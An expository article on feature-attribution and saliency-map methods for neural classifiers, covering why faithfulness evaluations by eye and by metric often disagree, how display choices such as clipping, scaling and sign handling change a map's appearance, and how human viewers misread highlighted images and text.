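# Why qualitative and quantitative evaluations of explanation methods give ambiguous results

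## Explanation methods, the two ways of evaluating them, and what counts as an ambiguous result

An explanation method takes a trained model and one input and returns an account of why the model produced its output. The best-known methods date from 2013 to 2017, and researchers built most of them for neural networks that recognise objects in photographs, but their proposed uses are now much broader. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a clinician who wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, a developer looking for the feature that caused a model's error, and lenders in the United States, who must by law give a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the refusal. An inaccurate explanation can do harm in any of these cases, so researchers test the methods, either by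 inspecting their output or by computing scores. Quite often, these tests do not settle which method is right.

### Class scores and attributions

An image classifier takes an image $x$ and computes a class score $S_c(x)$ for every class $c$, such as "boat" or "horse". The class with the highest score is the classifier's answer. Many classifiers then convert the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The conversion matters for explanation because a fall in the "aeroplane" score can raise the probability of "boat" even if the "boat" score stays the same.

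An attribution is a list of numbers, one per input feature, that estimate how much each feature mattered to the output. A feature might be the applicant's income in a loan application, a word in a text, or a pixel in a photograph. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 150,000 input values, as Abhishek and Kamath (2022) note in their survey *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision*. People therefore rarely read an attribution for an image as numbers. They arrange the numbers in the shape of the image and colour them, often with red for pixels that raised the class score and blue for pixels that lowered it. The resulting picture is a saliency map.

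### How the common methods work

The oldest gradient method, usually called the gradient, measures how much the class score would change if a pixel changed very slightly. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the weights would show which pixels mattered. A neural network behaves approximately like a weighted sum close to any given image, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the class score with respect to each pixel. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) displayed the size of these derivatives as a map.

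Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) justifies the product as a first approximation of how the output would change if the input were zero. The gradient alone and gradient times input can give opposite answers even about a simple model. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of an investor whose capital in ten years is $C = 1.05a + 10b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the sums put into two investments. The gradient is 1.05 for $a$ and 10 for $b$, so $b$ matters more. If the investor has put 100,000 into $a$ and 1,000 into $b$, gradient times input gives 105,000 for $a$ and 10,000 for $b$, so $a$ matters more. Both answers are correct, because the gradient measures how much the next coin put into each investment would add to the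 final capital, while gradient times input measures how much of that capital comes from each investment.

Derivatives have a further weakness, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate with a model of one variable. Its output climbs from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 from there on. At an input of 2 the curve is flat, the derivative is zero, and the gradient assigns no importance to the only feature there is. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the derivative along a straight line from a neutral starting input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

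$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the average slope between 0 and 2 is one half. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in the output. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the score at $x$ and the score at $x'$.

Another defect of derivatives is that they tend to fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) deal with this in *SmoothGrad* by adding random noise to the image, computing a gradient map for each noisy copy, and averaging the maps. They saw little improvement beyond 50 copies.

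Guided Backpropagation changes how the gradient is calculated. A network's derivatives come from a pass that runs backwards through its layers, and *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) sets every negative signal to zero during this pass. The resulting pictures are much sharper, but by the paper's own account they no longer show a true gradient.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last convolutional layer, near the end of the network. This layer holds a stack of small grids, each responding to some visual pattern in different parts of the image. The method weights each grid by the average derivative of the class score with respect to its cells, adds the weighted grids together and discards negative values. For the networks in the paper, this gives a map of 14 by 14 cells, which looks like a soft blob when stretched over the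 photograph.

Occlusion needs no derivatives. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across the image and recorded how far the probability of the correct class fell at each position. The method is easy to understand, but the result depends on the size of the square. Ancona and colleagues found that only larger patches highlighted the main subject.

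*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP starts from the model's average output when no feature is known, reveals the features one by one, and credits each with the resulting change in output. Because the credit depends on the order, SHAP averages over all possible orders. The exact calculation is rarely feasible, so users approximate it, often by assuming that the features are independent.

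Integrated Gradients, occlusion and SHAP all need to replace absent features with some other value, such as a black image, a grey square or an average over other data. Most papers call this replacement value the baseline.

Two well-founded methods can disagree even when they use the same replacement values. Sundararajan and colleagues take the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and zero as the replacement value for both. Integrated Gradients, their own method, gives all the credit to $x_1$ because the smaller number determines the result. The Shapley value splits the credit equally. Both attributions add up to the correct total, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either is "somewhat subjective". A disagreement between methods is therefore not by itself evidence that one of them is wrong.

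### Why there is normally no correct answer to compare with

Researchers usually can't test an explanation method by comparing its attributions with the correct ones, because they don't know which pixels mattered to the model and are using the method to find out.

Anyone with access to a neural network can inspect every weight and repeat the arithmetic, but a complete record of that arithmetic is just the model again. Selvaraju and colleagues observe that a fully faithful explanation could be the entire description of the model, which nobody could read. A useful explanation has to be a short, correct summary, and there is no independent standard for what it should contain. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) conclude in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that people cannot judge whether an explanation matches the model, and for similar reasons cannot supply correct examples to test against.

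Researchers use substitutes instead. Selvaraju and colleagues measured how closely other methods' maps agreed with occlusion maps across 2,510 photographs. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking and 0 is none, Grad-CAM scored 0.254 and Guided Backpropagation 0.168. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful to the model. The scores show only that Grad-CAM is closer to occlusion than Guided Backpropagation is, though still not very close. Occlusion is itself an explanation method, and someone has to choose its patch size and colour. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reports the general objection that such comparisons assume one of the methods is already nearly ideal.

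Researchers can build artificial data in which they have planted the answer, but a method that succeeds on it may not succeed on the data people care about. This difficulty remains with newer models. The 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes faithfulness as an "open validation problem", which researchers approach through proxies that rest on different assumptions.

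### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to a person. The two differ most clearly when a model is right for a strange reason, because a faithful explanation will then look implausible.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on a standard collection of photographs with 20 kinds of object. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that summarises the textures in different areas of an image and applies a weighted sum. The two did about equally well on boats, with average precision of 77 per cent for the network and 71 per cent for the older design. Saliency maps, made by passing the class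 score backwards from layer to layer, highlighted the outline of the boat for the network but the water at the bottom of the picture for the Fisher vector classifier. In the Fisher vector classifier, boats that hid part of the water even counted against the class "boat".

The maps alone could not establish that the older Fisher vector classifier relied on water, because the method that produced them might have been wrong. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) had already measured the effect by dividing the average relevance of pixels outside the box around an object by the average inside it, but that ratio comes from the same kind of map and could be wrong for the same reason. A photograph of a shipwreck on dry land gave better evidence. The neural network still found support for "boat" in the outline of the wreck, while the Fisher vector classifier labelled the image "aeroplane". This is only one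 unusual photograph, but it tests the classifier's behaviour directly.

Suppose one saliency map for the Fisher vector classifier highlights the water and another highlights the hull. The water map is faithful, but most people would call it a poor explanation of why a picture shows a boat. The hull map is plausible but unfaithful. For the neural network, the same hull map would be both plausible and faithful, so people can't tell whether the map is faithful just by looking at it.

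### Looking at maps and computing scores

Qualitative evaluation means looking at the maps. Smilkov and colleagues chose it for SmoothGrad because they had no correct answers to measure against. They checked whether the highlighted area lay on the object rather than the background, and whether the map for "monkey" concentrated on the monkey in a photograph that also showed a spoon. Both are reasonable hopes for a good classifier, but the first criterion would count against the faithful map of the water. Smilkov and colleagues also acknowledged that the scattered dots in a gradient map may be an artefact or may show what the network really uses.

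Quantitative evaluation means computing a score. Chaszczewicz writes that none of the early gradient methods had a quantitative evaluation when it first appeared. This is slightly too strong, because Selvaraju and colleagues computed correlations, and Simonyan and colleagues entered their maps in a contest for locating objects, where the true position was among their five guesses a little over half the time. But maps score well in such a contest when they match boxes that people have drawn, so a computed score can measure plausibility, just as visual inspection can.

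Scores meant to measure faithfulness usually involve altering the input. A typical procedure alters the pixels with the highest attributions and measures how far the class score falls, assuming that a good attribution should produce a large fall. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that the altered image may be unlike anything in the network's training data, and that this alone may lower the score. They could think of no empirical test that distinguished among errors caused by the altered data, the model and the explanation method. They therefore argued instead from axioms, which are properties that any attribution should have. As the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ shows, the axioms still leave some choices to personal judgment.

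A score also needs something to be compared with. *XAI-Units* (2025) points out that most metrics give only a rough idea of how a method performs relative to its competitors, because correct attributions are missing. One useful comparison is a control, a ranking of features that ignores the model, such as a random order or the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. The edge detector is a strong control because some saliency maps look very much like its output.

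### Kinds of ambiguous result

Evaluations can fail to settle a question either because their results are clear but contradict each other, or because they are unclear.

A rank reversal is a contradiction in which two evaluations put the same explanation methods in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues give a formal version for single explanations. Here $e \succ_F e'$ means that metric $F$ scores explanation $e$ as more faithful than $e'$. Two metrics $F$ and $F'$ are "rank-non-equivalent" if there is some model score, some input and some pair of explanations for which $e \succ_F e'$ and $e' \succ_{F'} e$. Because one such case is enough, the definition shows that reversals can happen but not how often. They are not rare, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites work by Tomsett and colleagues in which popular metrics agreed only weakly. Where a reversal is possible, the choice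 of metric partly determines which explanation ranks higher, and Shanklin and colleagues argue that this choice therefore needs its own justification.

An indeterminate outcome supports no verdict at all, even when there is only one metric and nothing contradicts it. It takes several forms:

- A tie, in which the scores lie too close together to rank the methods.
- A score no better than a control, so that ignoring the model would have done as well.
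- Curves that cross, with one method ahead after a few pixels are gone and another ahead after many.
- A null result with two readings, in which an expected change fails to appear and either the explanation method or the test could be the reason.
- A score with no scale, which puts methods in order although nobody knows what value would be good enough.
- A failure with two possible causes, where a map looks wrong because the model relies on the wrong thing or because the explanation misrepresents the model.

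A rank reversal can also happen by chance. If two methods are equally good on both metrics, and the small differences in their scores come only from the choice of images and are independent between the metrics, the metrics will rank the methods in opposite orders about half the time.

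## How display choices change what a saliency map appears to show

People who evaluate an explanation method by eye see a picture of the attribution, and the same attribution can produce very different pictures. Making a saliency map involves combining the colour channels, deciding how to treat negative values, scaling the values to a brightness range, limiting the extreme ones, perhaps smoothing the result, choosing colours, and often laying the map over the photograph. Software toolkits have defaults for most of these steps, so users can make these choices without noticing. Smilkov and colleagues found that converting values to colours is "surprisingly nuanced" and greatly affects the impression a map gives.

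### One attribution, several pictures

Suppose an explanation method gives four pixels the attributions 0.9, −0.8, 0.1 and 5.0. A positive number means that the pixel raised the class score, and a negative number means that it lowered the score. The table shows how strongly each pixel would appear, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (full colour).

| Display | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.1 | 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute values, divided by the maximum | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 1 |
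| Absolute values, clipped at 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Positive values only, clipped at 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Signed values, clipped at 1 | 0.9 (red) | 0.8 (blue) | 0.1 (red) | 1 (red) |

Dividing by the maximum leaves only the last pixel clearly visible. Clipping at 1 (replacing every larger value with 1) makes three pixels bright when the display uses absolute values. The last pixel looks hardly more important than the first, although its attribution is more than five times as large. The second pixel has a negative attribution, but it looks like evidence for the class when the display uses absolute values, and it disappears when the display shows only positive values, as if it had no effect on the model's output.

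### Combining the colour channels

A pixel in a colour image has three input values, for red, green and blue, and therefore three attributions. Most displays merge these into one number, and the result can depend on whether they add the attributions before or after taking absolute values. If the attributions are 3, −3 and 0, adding first gives 0 and the pixel disappears, while taking absolute values first gives 6. Captum, Meta's toolkit for explaining models, adds first. The example code in *Visualizing Results*, a guide to the Zennit toolkit, takes absolute values first. The same attributions could therefore produce a blank pixel in one picture and a bright one in the other.

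Adding the signed attributions of a pixel's three colour channels makes sense for Integrated Gradients and SHAP, because their attributions add up to a change in the model's output. The sum is therefore the pixel's total contribution. However, if the channels' positive and negative attributions cancel, the pixel looks the same as one that had no effect.

### Keeping or dropping the sign

Smilkov and colleagues found that the usefulness of the gradient's sign depends on the dataset. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the digits are always white, so a positive gradient indicates support for the class. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, taking the gradient's absolute value gave clearer maps. They suggest this may be because the sign depends on context. A dark ball on a bright background, for example, has a negative gradient, while a white ball on a dark background has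 a positive one.

The sign also means different things for different methods. A negative gradient means that brightening the pixel would lower the score. The pixel can still support the class, since the dark ball in this example may be why the classifier predicts "ball". A negative attribution from Integrated Gradients or SHAP means that the pixel lowered the score compared with its replacement value. Dropping the sign may therefore lose little information in a gradient map but a great deal in a SHAP map.

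Displaying absolute values removes the sign of each value, which would be a serious loss for the Fisher vector classifier, where boats that hid part of the water counted against the class "boat". The map could highlight the hull along with the water, and a viewer would probably conclude that the classifier had recognised the boat.

Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, distinguish two sources of negative values. Some negative values lie right beside positive ones, probably because the network detects edges and the two signs fall on either side of an edge. These mostly add clutter. Others cover a whole object or region that counts against the predicted class. Because nobody can tell in advance which kind an image contains, they recommend showing experts both signs at first and hiding the negative values only if they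 prove redundant. They also warn that unsigned maps of two very different networks can look alike, as Sundararajan and Taly had already argued in 2018 in a dispute over randomisation tests.

### Scaling and clipping

Many displays rescale each map separately so that its strongest pixel gets the full colour. This makes weak attributions visible but hides how weak they are. A map with a maximum of 0.001 looks as strong as one with a maximum of 5. *CHiQPM* (2025), which presents an image classifier built from interpretable features, avoids this by multiplying each feature's map by an extra factor. The factor is the feature's activation in the image divided by its average activation in images where it is active, capped at 1, so a barely active feature gets a faint map.

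Another common rule, min–max scaling, assigns the smallest value to one end of the colour scale and the largest to the other. Zennit does this by default, with colours that run from blue through white to red. In the four-pixel example, white falls at 2.1, halfway between −0.8 and 5.0. The pixels with 0.9 and 0.1 both turn blue, the colour for evidence against the class, although both attributions are positive. Zennit's guide warns that this combination can make an attribution look predominantly negative, and recommends a symmetric scale, with zero at white, when the sign is meaningful.

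*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025), a replication study, tested a method for contrasting the evidence for one class with the evidence for its rivals. With FullGrad, which sums gradients from across the network, the maps were negative everywhere, but after normalisation they resembled the contrasting maps that other methods had produced. The reviewers conceded that this contrast depends on the normalisation and on an assumption that positive and negative contributions are evenly distributed.

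Clipping is necessary because attributions for photographs tend to include a few very large values. Smilkov and colleagues report that maps may come out almost entirely black without it, and that capping values at the 99th percentile is enough to prevent this. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the attribution is visible in an unclipped map. In a photograph a network had labelled "fireboat", the visible part of the Integrated Gradients map corresponded roughly to the 500 strongest pixels, which held only 7.7 per cent of the total attribution. The map showed the water jets on the left but neither the jets on the right nor the boat. For the three explanation methods they examined, showing 80 per cent of the attribution would take around 150,000 pixels out of a million. Clipping the fireboat map at the 99th percentile made much more of the attribution visible, but made the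 top 1 per cent of pixels indistinguishable from one another.

Toolkits differ in which values they treat as extreme. In an image of a million pixels, the 99th-percentile rule caps about 10,000. Captum's default caps the strongest pixels that together account for 2 per cent of the total attribution. In the fireboat image, where 500 pixels accounted for 7.7 per cent, it would cap at most about 130. In the four-pixel example, Captum's rule caps nothing, because the pixel with a value of 5.0 alone accounts for 74 per cent of the total.

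*Expresso-AI* (2026), which describes a system that looks for signs of depression in videos, scales the saliency values for a whole clip together and leaves 2 per cent of them outside the range as outliers. It reports surprisingly smooth maps, where maps for single images are usually speckled, and attributes the smoothness to the scaling. But dividing every value by the same number cannot smooth a map, so the treatment of outliers or the video model probably contributed.

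Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues asked five ophthalmologists to compare different displays of the same attributions for a network that detects diabetic eye disease. Two of the five judged each image. Across 87 images, they preferred the unclipped map to a clipped one by about two to one. The unclipped map more often missed important features, while the clipped one more often highlighted features that the doctors considered irrelevant. On another 51 images, they preferred outlines around the important regions to the clipped map, again by about two to one. Because the attributions were the same in each comparison, these preferences cannot reflect a difference in faithfulness.

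A feature that looks irrelevant to a doctor may still matter to the network. One clipped map highlighted a notch at the edge of the retinal photograph, which is not a sign of disease. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues suggest that some makes of camera may have supplied more images of certain kinds of case, and that the network therefore learned to use the notch. Hiding the notch would have made the map look better to a doctor but concealed a possible fault in the model.

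### Smoothing, colours and the photograph underneath

Some toolkits smooth a map before displaying it. The pytorch-grad-cam *Introduction* offers two options under the heading "Smoothing to get nice looking CAMs" (CAMs are maps of the Grad-CAM type). The stated aims are to reduce noise and to make the map "fit better on the objects". One option averages maps over flipped, brightened and darkened copies of the image, which tends to centre the map on the object. A better fit makes the map more plausible, but it makes the map more faithful only if the model used the object. TruLens' *Visualization Methods* describes a masked display that by default blurs the attributions, keeps only positive values and applies a threshold.

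Smoothing can still help. Rao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, built networks in which some parts of the image could not affect the output, and Integrated Gradients did well on them after its maps were smoothed. But a model may rely on a fine texture that looks like noise, and Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues warn that cleaning up the map could then misrepresent the model. They suggest making the clean-up a separate control.

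A colour scale can add structure that isn't in the attributions. A rainbow scale passes through several hues, so a gradual change in attribution can look like a series of distinct bands. *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (2025) acknowledges the controversy over rainbow scales but uses one because they are still the norm for saliency maps. AiTLAS, a toolkit for satellite images, uses one by default for Grad-CAM. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which studies how to classify electrical power disturbances, uses the cividis scale instead. Equal steps in value look like equal steps in colour on this scale, and colour-blind readers can read it. However, the paper applies min–max scaling first, so a map with values from 10 to 12 would fill the same colour range as one with values from 0 to 12.

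The last step is to overlay the map on the photograph. Keras' *Grad-CAM class activation visualization*, an official example for the machine-learning library, gives the map an opacity of 0.4, and Captum's default for overlays is 0.5. A more opaque overlay obscures the photograph, while a less opaque one lets the object's outline show through, and a viewer may mistake the photograph's detail for the map's. The risk is greatest with Grad-CAM. When a 14 by 14 grid covers an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers 256 pixels, and any variation within a cell comes from interpolation. Captum can also multiply the photograph by the attribution, which leaves black pixels black however important they were.

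### Choices that change the numbers themselves

Several choices that look like matters of presentation are made before the attribution is computed. One is the shape and size of the patches that occlusion and related methods hide. RISE, one such method, hides many random combinations of patches and averages the results. Sakowicz (2021), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, observed that large patches gave coarse maps and very small ones gave noisy maps unless the number of masks exceeded 10,000.

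Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, measured how much such decisions matter. They recombined the components of five perturbation-based methods into more than 300 procedures and tested them on three networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Each procedure divided the image either into a 7 by 7 grid or, using the SLIC algorithm, into about 49 irregular segments of similar colour. The procedures also differed in how many combinations of segments they hid and how they selected those combinations. Some gave every pixel in a segment the same attribution, while others blended the attributions of neighbouring segments so that each pixel had its own value.

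To score a procedure, Pihlgren and Främling hid pixels in ten steps, once starting with the least relevant and once with the most relevant. The score is the average output for the predicted class in the first run minus the average in the second, so higher is better. SHAP scored 14.5 per cent with a grid and one value per segment, and 18.3 with SLIC and one value per pixel. The same change raised LIME, which fits a weighted sum to the model's responses, from 14.9 to 18.2, and RISE from 15.9 to 18.8. Within any one of these set-ups, the scores for LIME, SHAP, RISE and PDA never differed by more than 1.4 points. CIU scored lower, but they never ran it with the sampling schemes that gave the other methods their best results.

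These averages hide some large differences between methods. With only 50 randomly chosen combinations of hidden segments, PDA and RISE scored 16.0 while LIME and SHAP scored 6.8. How the combinations were chosen mattered even more than the segments did. With thousands of samples, LIME scored 25.8 when the combinations were random and 18.2 when sampling started with those that hid very few or nearly all segments. Replacing one blurring technique with another on the same grid changed the scores by at most 0.3 points. The benefit of smoothing came from giving each pixel its own value, and part of it may come from the test, which has to break ties arbitrarily when all pixels in a segment have the same attribution.

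The study uses a single metric, and Pihlgren and Främling say that nobody knows whether maps with higher scores are more useful to people. Still, the study undermines comparisons between ready-made methods. If RISE beats the original LIME, the reason may be RISE's blurred masks, which LIME could also use.

Integrated Gradients depends on a different early choice, the starting image $x'$, which many papers call the reference image. Its formula includes the factor $x_i - x'_i$, so a pixel that matches the reference image gets an attribution of exactly zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows this with a photograph of a killer whale. With a black reference image, the black parts of the whale stay dark in the map, and a viewer can't tell whether the network ignored them or whether they are dark only because they match the reference.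 The same problem can occur with medical data. If the reference value for blood sugar is zero, a patient's blood sugar of zero gets no attribution, although that level would be fatal.

Sturmfels and colleagues tried several alternative reference images. The image furthest from the original in pixel values avoids the problem of matching colours, but it contains so much information about the original that it does not represent missing information. A blurred copy favours fine detail, because pixels that resemble their neighbours hardly change under blurring. Random noise matches some pixels by chance. Averaging over many reference images from the training data reduces these chance matches, but *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that it often exaggerates the importance of irrelevant background. Sturmfels and colleagues did not conclude which reference image is best. In *The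 (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017), Kindermans and colleagues also found that different reference images produced different maps.

### Whether a fixed display convention would solve the problem

One response would be for researchers to agree on a single way of displaying attributions. Current defaults differ widely, as their treatment of the four-pixel example shows. The table includes SHAP's own plotting code, as reproduced by the software-security company Snyk, and SignXAI, a toolkit that emphasises signed maps.

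| Toolkit | Sign | Top of the scale | How the −0.8 pixel looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | Absolute values | Caps the top 2 per cent of total attribution | Faint blue, like the 0.9 pixel |
| Zennit | Signed | Maximum, with the minimum at the other end | Full blue; the 0.9 pixel is blue too |
| SHAP's image plot | Signed | 99.9th percentile of absolute values | Faint blue; the 0.9 pixel is faint red |
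| SignXAI | Signed | 99th percentile of absolute values | Faint blue; the 0.9 pixel is faint red |

A shared display convention would make saliency maps from different papers easier to compare. The reviewers who replicated the class-contrasting method found that their maps differed from the published ones and suspected that the display was responsible. They couldn't confirm this because the original paper didn't describe its display procedure. Either a convention or a full description would have removed that uncertainty.

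No display convention is neutral between signed and unsigned methods. If every map used absolute values, SHAP and Integrated Gradients would lose the distinction between evidence for and against a class. With red and blue for every map, a gradient map of the dark ball would appear to show evidence against "ball". Grad-CAM maps would have no blue because, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains, the method's final step keeps only positive contributions. Next to a SHAP map with blue areas, a Grad-CAM map would suggest that nothing in the image counted against the class, when the method can't show such evidence.

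Even a fixed clipping rule would affect methods differently. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the top 1 per cent of values covers about 500 pixels. These may be scattered dots in a gradient map, but in a Grad-CAM map they cover about the area of two grid cells, so clipping flattens the peak of a single blob.

Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues propose letting users control the settings, for instance with a slider for clipping. A doctor can then check whether a feature appears only at one setting, but can also stop at the setting that shows what they expected. Publishing the raw attributions with the display settings would at least let others redraw the map.

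Computed scores avoid most of these difficulties because they are calculated from the attributions rather than the picture. Deletion scores, for example, depend only on the order of the attributions, so scaling has no effect on them. The choice about signs still matters, because the pixel with −0.8 ranks last of the four by value but third by absolute value.

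## How people judge saliency maps by eye

Two people can look at the same saliency map, displayed in the same way, and disagree about whether it is a good explanation. Neither can compare it directly with what the model did, so they compare it with something else, often what they would have looked at themselves. Researchers have studied how such judgements go wrong and have tried to replace opinions with tasks that have right answers, such as predicting the model's output.

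### What makes a map look right

People tend to prefer a map that marks the features they would have used, which is a form of confirmation bias. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) criticises papers that treat a match with human judgement as evidence for their own method. In one of its examples, a review contains the words "used to be my favorite". A person knows that "used to be" turns the praise into a complaint, so a map that colours the whole phrase as negative looks right. But if the model missed this and treated "favorite" as praise, the map would misrepresent how the model used the phrase.

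Some studies deliberately measure this agreement with the viewer. In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), participants marked the parts of a painting they considered relevant to a label such as "convex mirror", then ranked seven saliency maps for the same label. The ranking serves the study's purpose of finding which method best matches human attention, but it can't show which method is most faithful.

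An appealing map can come from a less accurate model. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) trained image classifiers to withstand small malicious changes to their inputs and added a step that smooths the network's internal signals. In a study of 65 people, participants found the smoothed networks' maps more sufficient and more trustworthy. But the smoothed network classified 66.6 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly on ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, while a normally trained one classified 96.3 per cent correctly. The maps may describe the smoothed network accurately, and Bhusal and colleagues report no loss on a faithfulness metric, but someone who chose a classifier by how trustworthy its maps looked could end up with the less accurate one.

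Viewers also have to supply much of the explanation themselves, because a map shows where the important pixels are but not what the model found there. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) shows a map that highlights the lines beneath a train, and suggests that the network may have learned to recognise trains by their rails. The map would look the same if the network had responded to any set of parallel lines, which is equally possible. Properties such as brightness and contrast belong to the whole image, so a map cannot mark them in a particular place. A map also cannot easily show that something was missing. When the network failed to recognise an object, its maps usually highlighted very little.

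Sharp outlines may make a map more convincing. Leavitt and Morcos (*Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, 2020) point out that edges attract people's attention and that gradient methods emphasise them, so the maps can look sensible whether or not they depend on the model (the next section describes tests of this). However, the evidence that people prefer such maps is mixed. Kares, Speith and colleagues (*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, 2025) predicted before collecting their data that people would prefer Guided Backpropagation, which mostly highlights edges, to Grad-CAM and LIME, but they found no significant differences in trust or satisfaction.

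The appearance of a method's maps can determine whether researchers test it. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, dropped the gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP after a pilot study because the maps were too noisy to be useful to participants. Alqaraawi and colleagues chose their method partly because pilot participants liked how its maps followed the contours of objects. These choices were reasonable for studies of usefulness, but because of them the studies provide little evidence about methods whose maps look untidy.

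What a viewer notices also depends on their expertise. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays by relying on a hospital's tag in the image. Recognising this as a fault requires knowing that the tag has no medical meaning. A radiologist could therefore be alarmed by a map that highlights the tag, while someone who can't read an X-ray might not see a problem.

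### Choosing the examples

A paper usually shows only a few maps, chosen by its authors. Suppose two explanation methods are equally good overall, and each gives the clearly better-looking map for 10 per cent of images. With 1,000 test images, the inventor of either method can choose the paper's four examples from about 100 flattering ones. Leavitt and Morcos note that such cherry-picking can be unintentional. A researcher who has spent months on a method may believe its best results are typical. Leavitt and Morcos recommend comparing the examples with a control, such as an edge detector, or showing where the examples fall in the distribution of all results.

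Leavitt and Morcos trace the problem to a lack of falsifiable hypotheses, meaning claims that could be proved wrong by observation. They compare looking at visualisations to a Rorschach test, in which people see their own ideas in an inkblot. If a map highlights a cat's ears, a viewer can conclude that the network recognises cats by their ears. If it highlights the sofa, the viewer can conclude that the network uses context. Almost any map would fit some story, so finding one that fits is weak evidence that the map is faithful.

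### How people read highlighted text

An attribution for a text often appears as coloured words, with stronger colours for more important ones. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether people read these colours correctly. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from online reviews and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to a model. The colours were random, so any influence on the ratings other than colour had to come from the sentence or the reader.

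The strength of the colour had by far the largest effect, as it should. But ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight characters, perhaps because longer words have a larger coloured area. Ratings were lower in longer sentences and rose gradually over the session. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than their colour alone would justify, which suggests that people partly rated how important the words seemed to them. One participant rated a red full stop only 3 because they couldn't see why it would matter. A model may well rely on punctuation, so the participant corrected the explanation using an assumption about the model that could be wrong.

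Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and then with 60 people and real attributions from Integrated Gradients. Word length had an effect every time, but some other effects were inconsistent. Capitalisation, for example, had a significant effect only in the German study. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) again found effects of word length, capitalisation and sentence order, this time with Wikipedia texts and SHAP values.

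Word length affects how important a word seems, so even a perfectly faithful attribution can give readers a slightly wrong impression. This matters most when two words have similar attributions, because a difference in length could then decide which one seems more important. Showing the attributions as bar charts removed the effect of word length.

### How practitioners choose between explanations

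Professionals often have to judge explanations that contradict each other. Of the 25 data scientists interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. How much methods disagree can depend on what counts as a feature. In the same study, the rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.90 between LIME and SHAP on segments of photographs, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad on individual pixels.

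They ran an online study to see how people resolve such disagreements, with 25 participants, about half from universities and half from industry. The model was a neural network that rated criminal defendants as low or high risk from seven features, including age, race and the number of previous crimes. Participants saw five pairs of bar charts, with the two charts in each pair coming from different methods. If they thought the two disagreed, they said which one they would rely on. They picked SHAP in 67 per cent of disagreements and gradient times input in 7 per cent.

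About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's general merits, such as its theory or how recently it had appeared. Another 32 per cent were based on intuition about the features, and 23 per cent were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. None of these reasons involves checking the explanation against the model, although theory can be a good reason to trust a method. Relying on intuition can also lead people to miss the most important findings. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and saw this as a possible sign of biased data. Someone who dismissed the same chart as implausible might have overlooked a discriminatory model.

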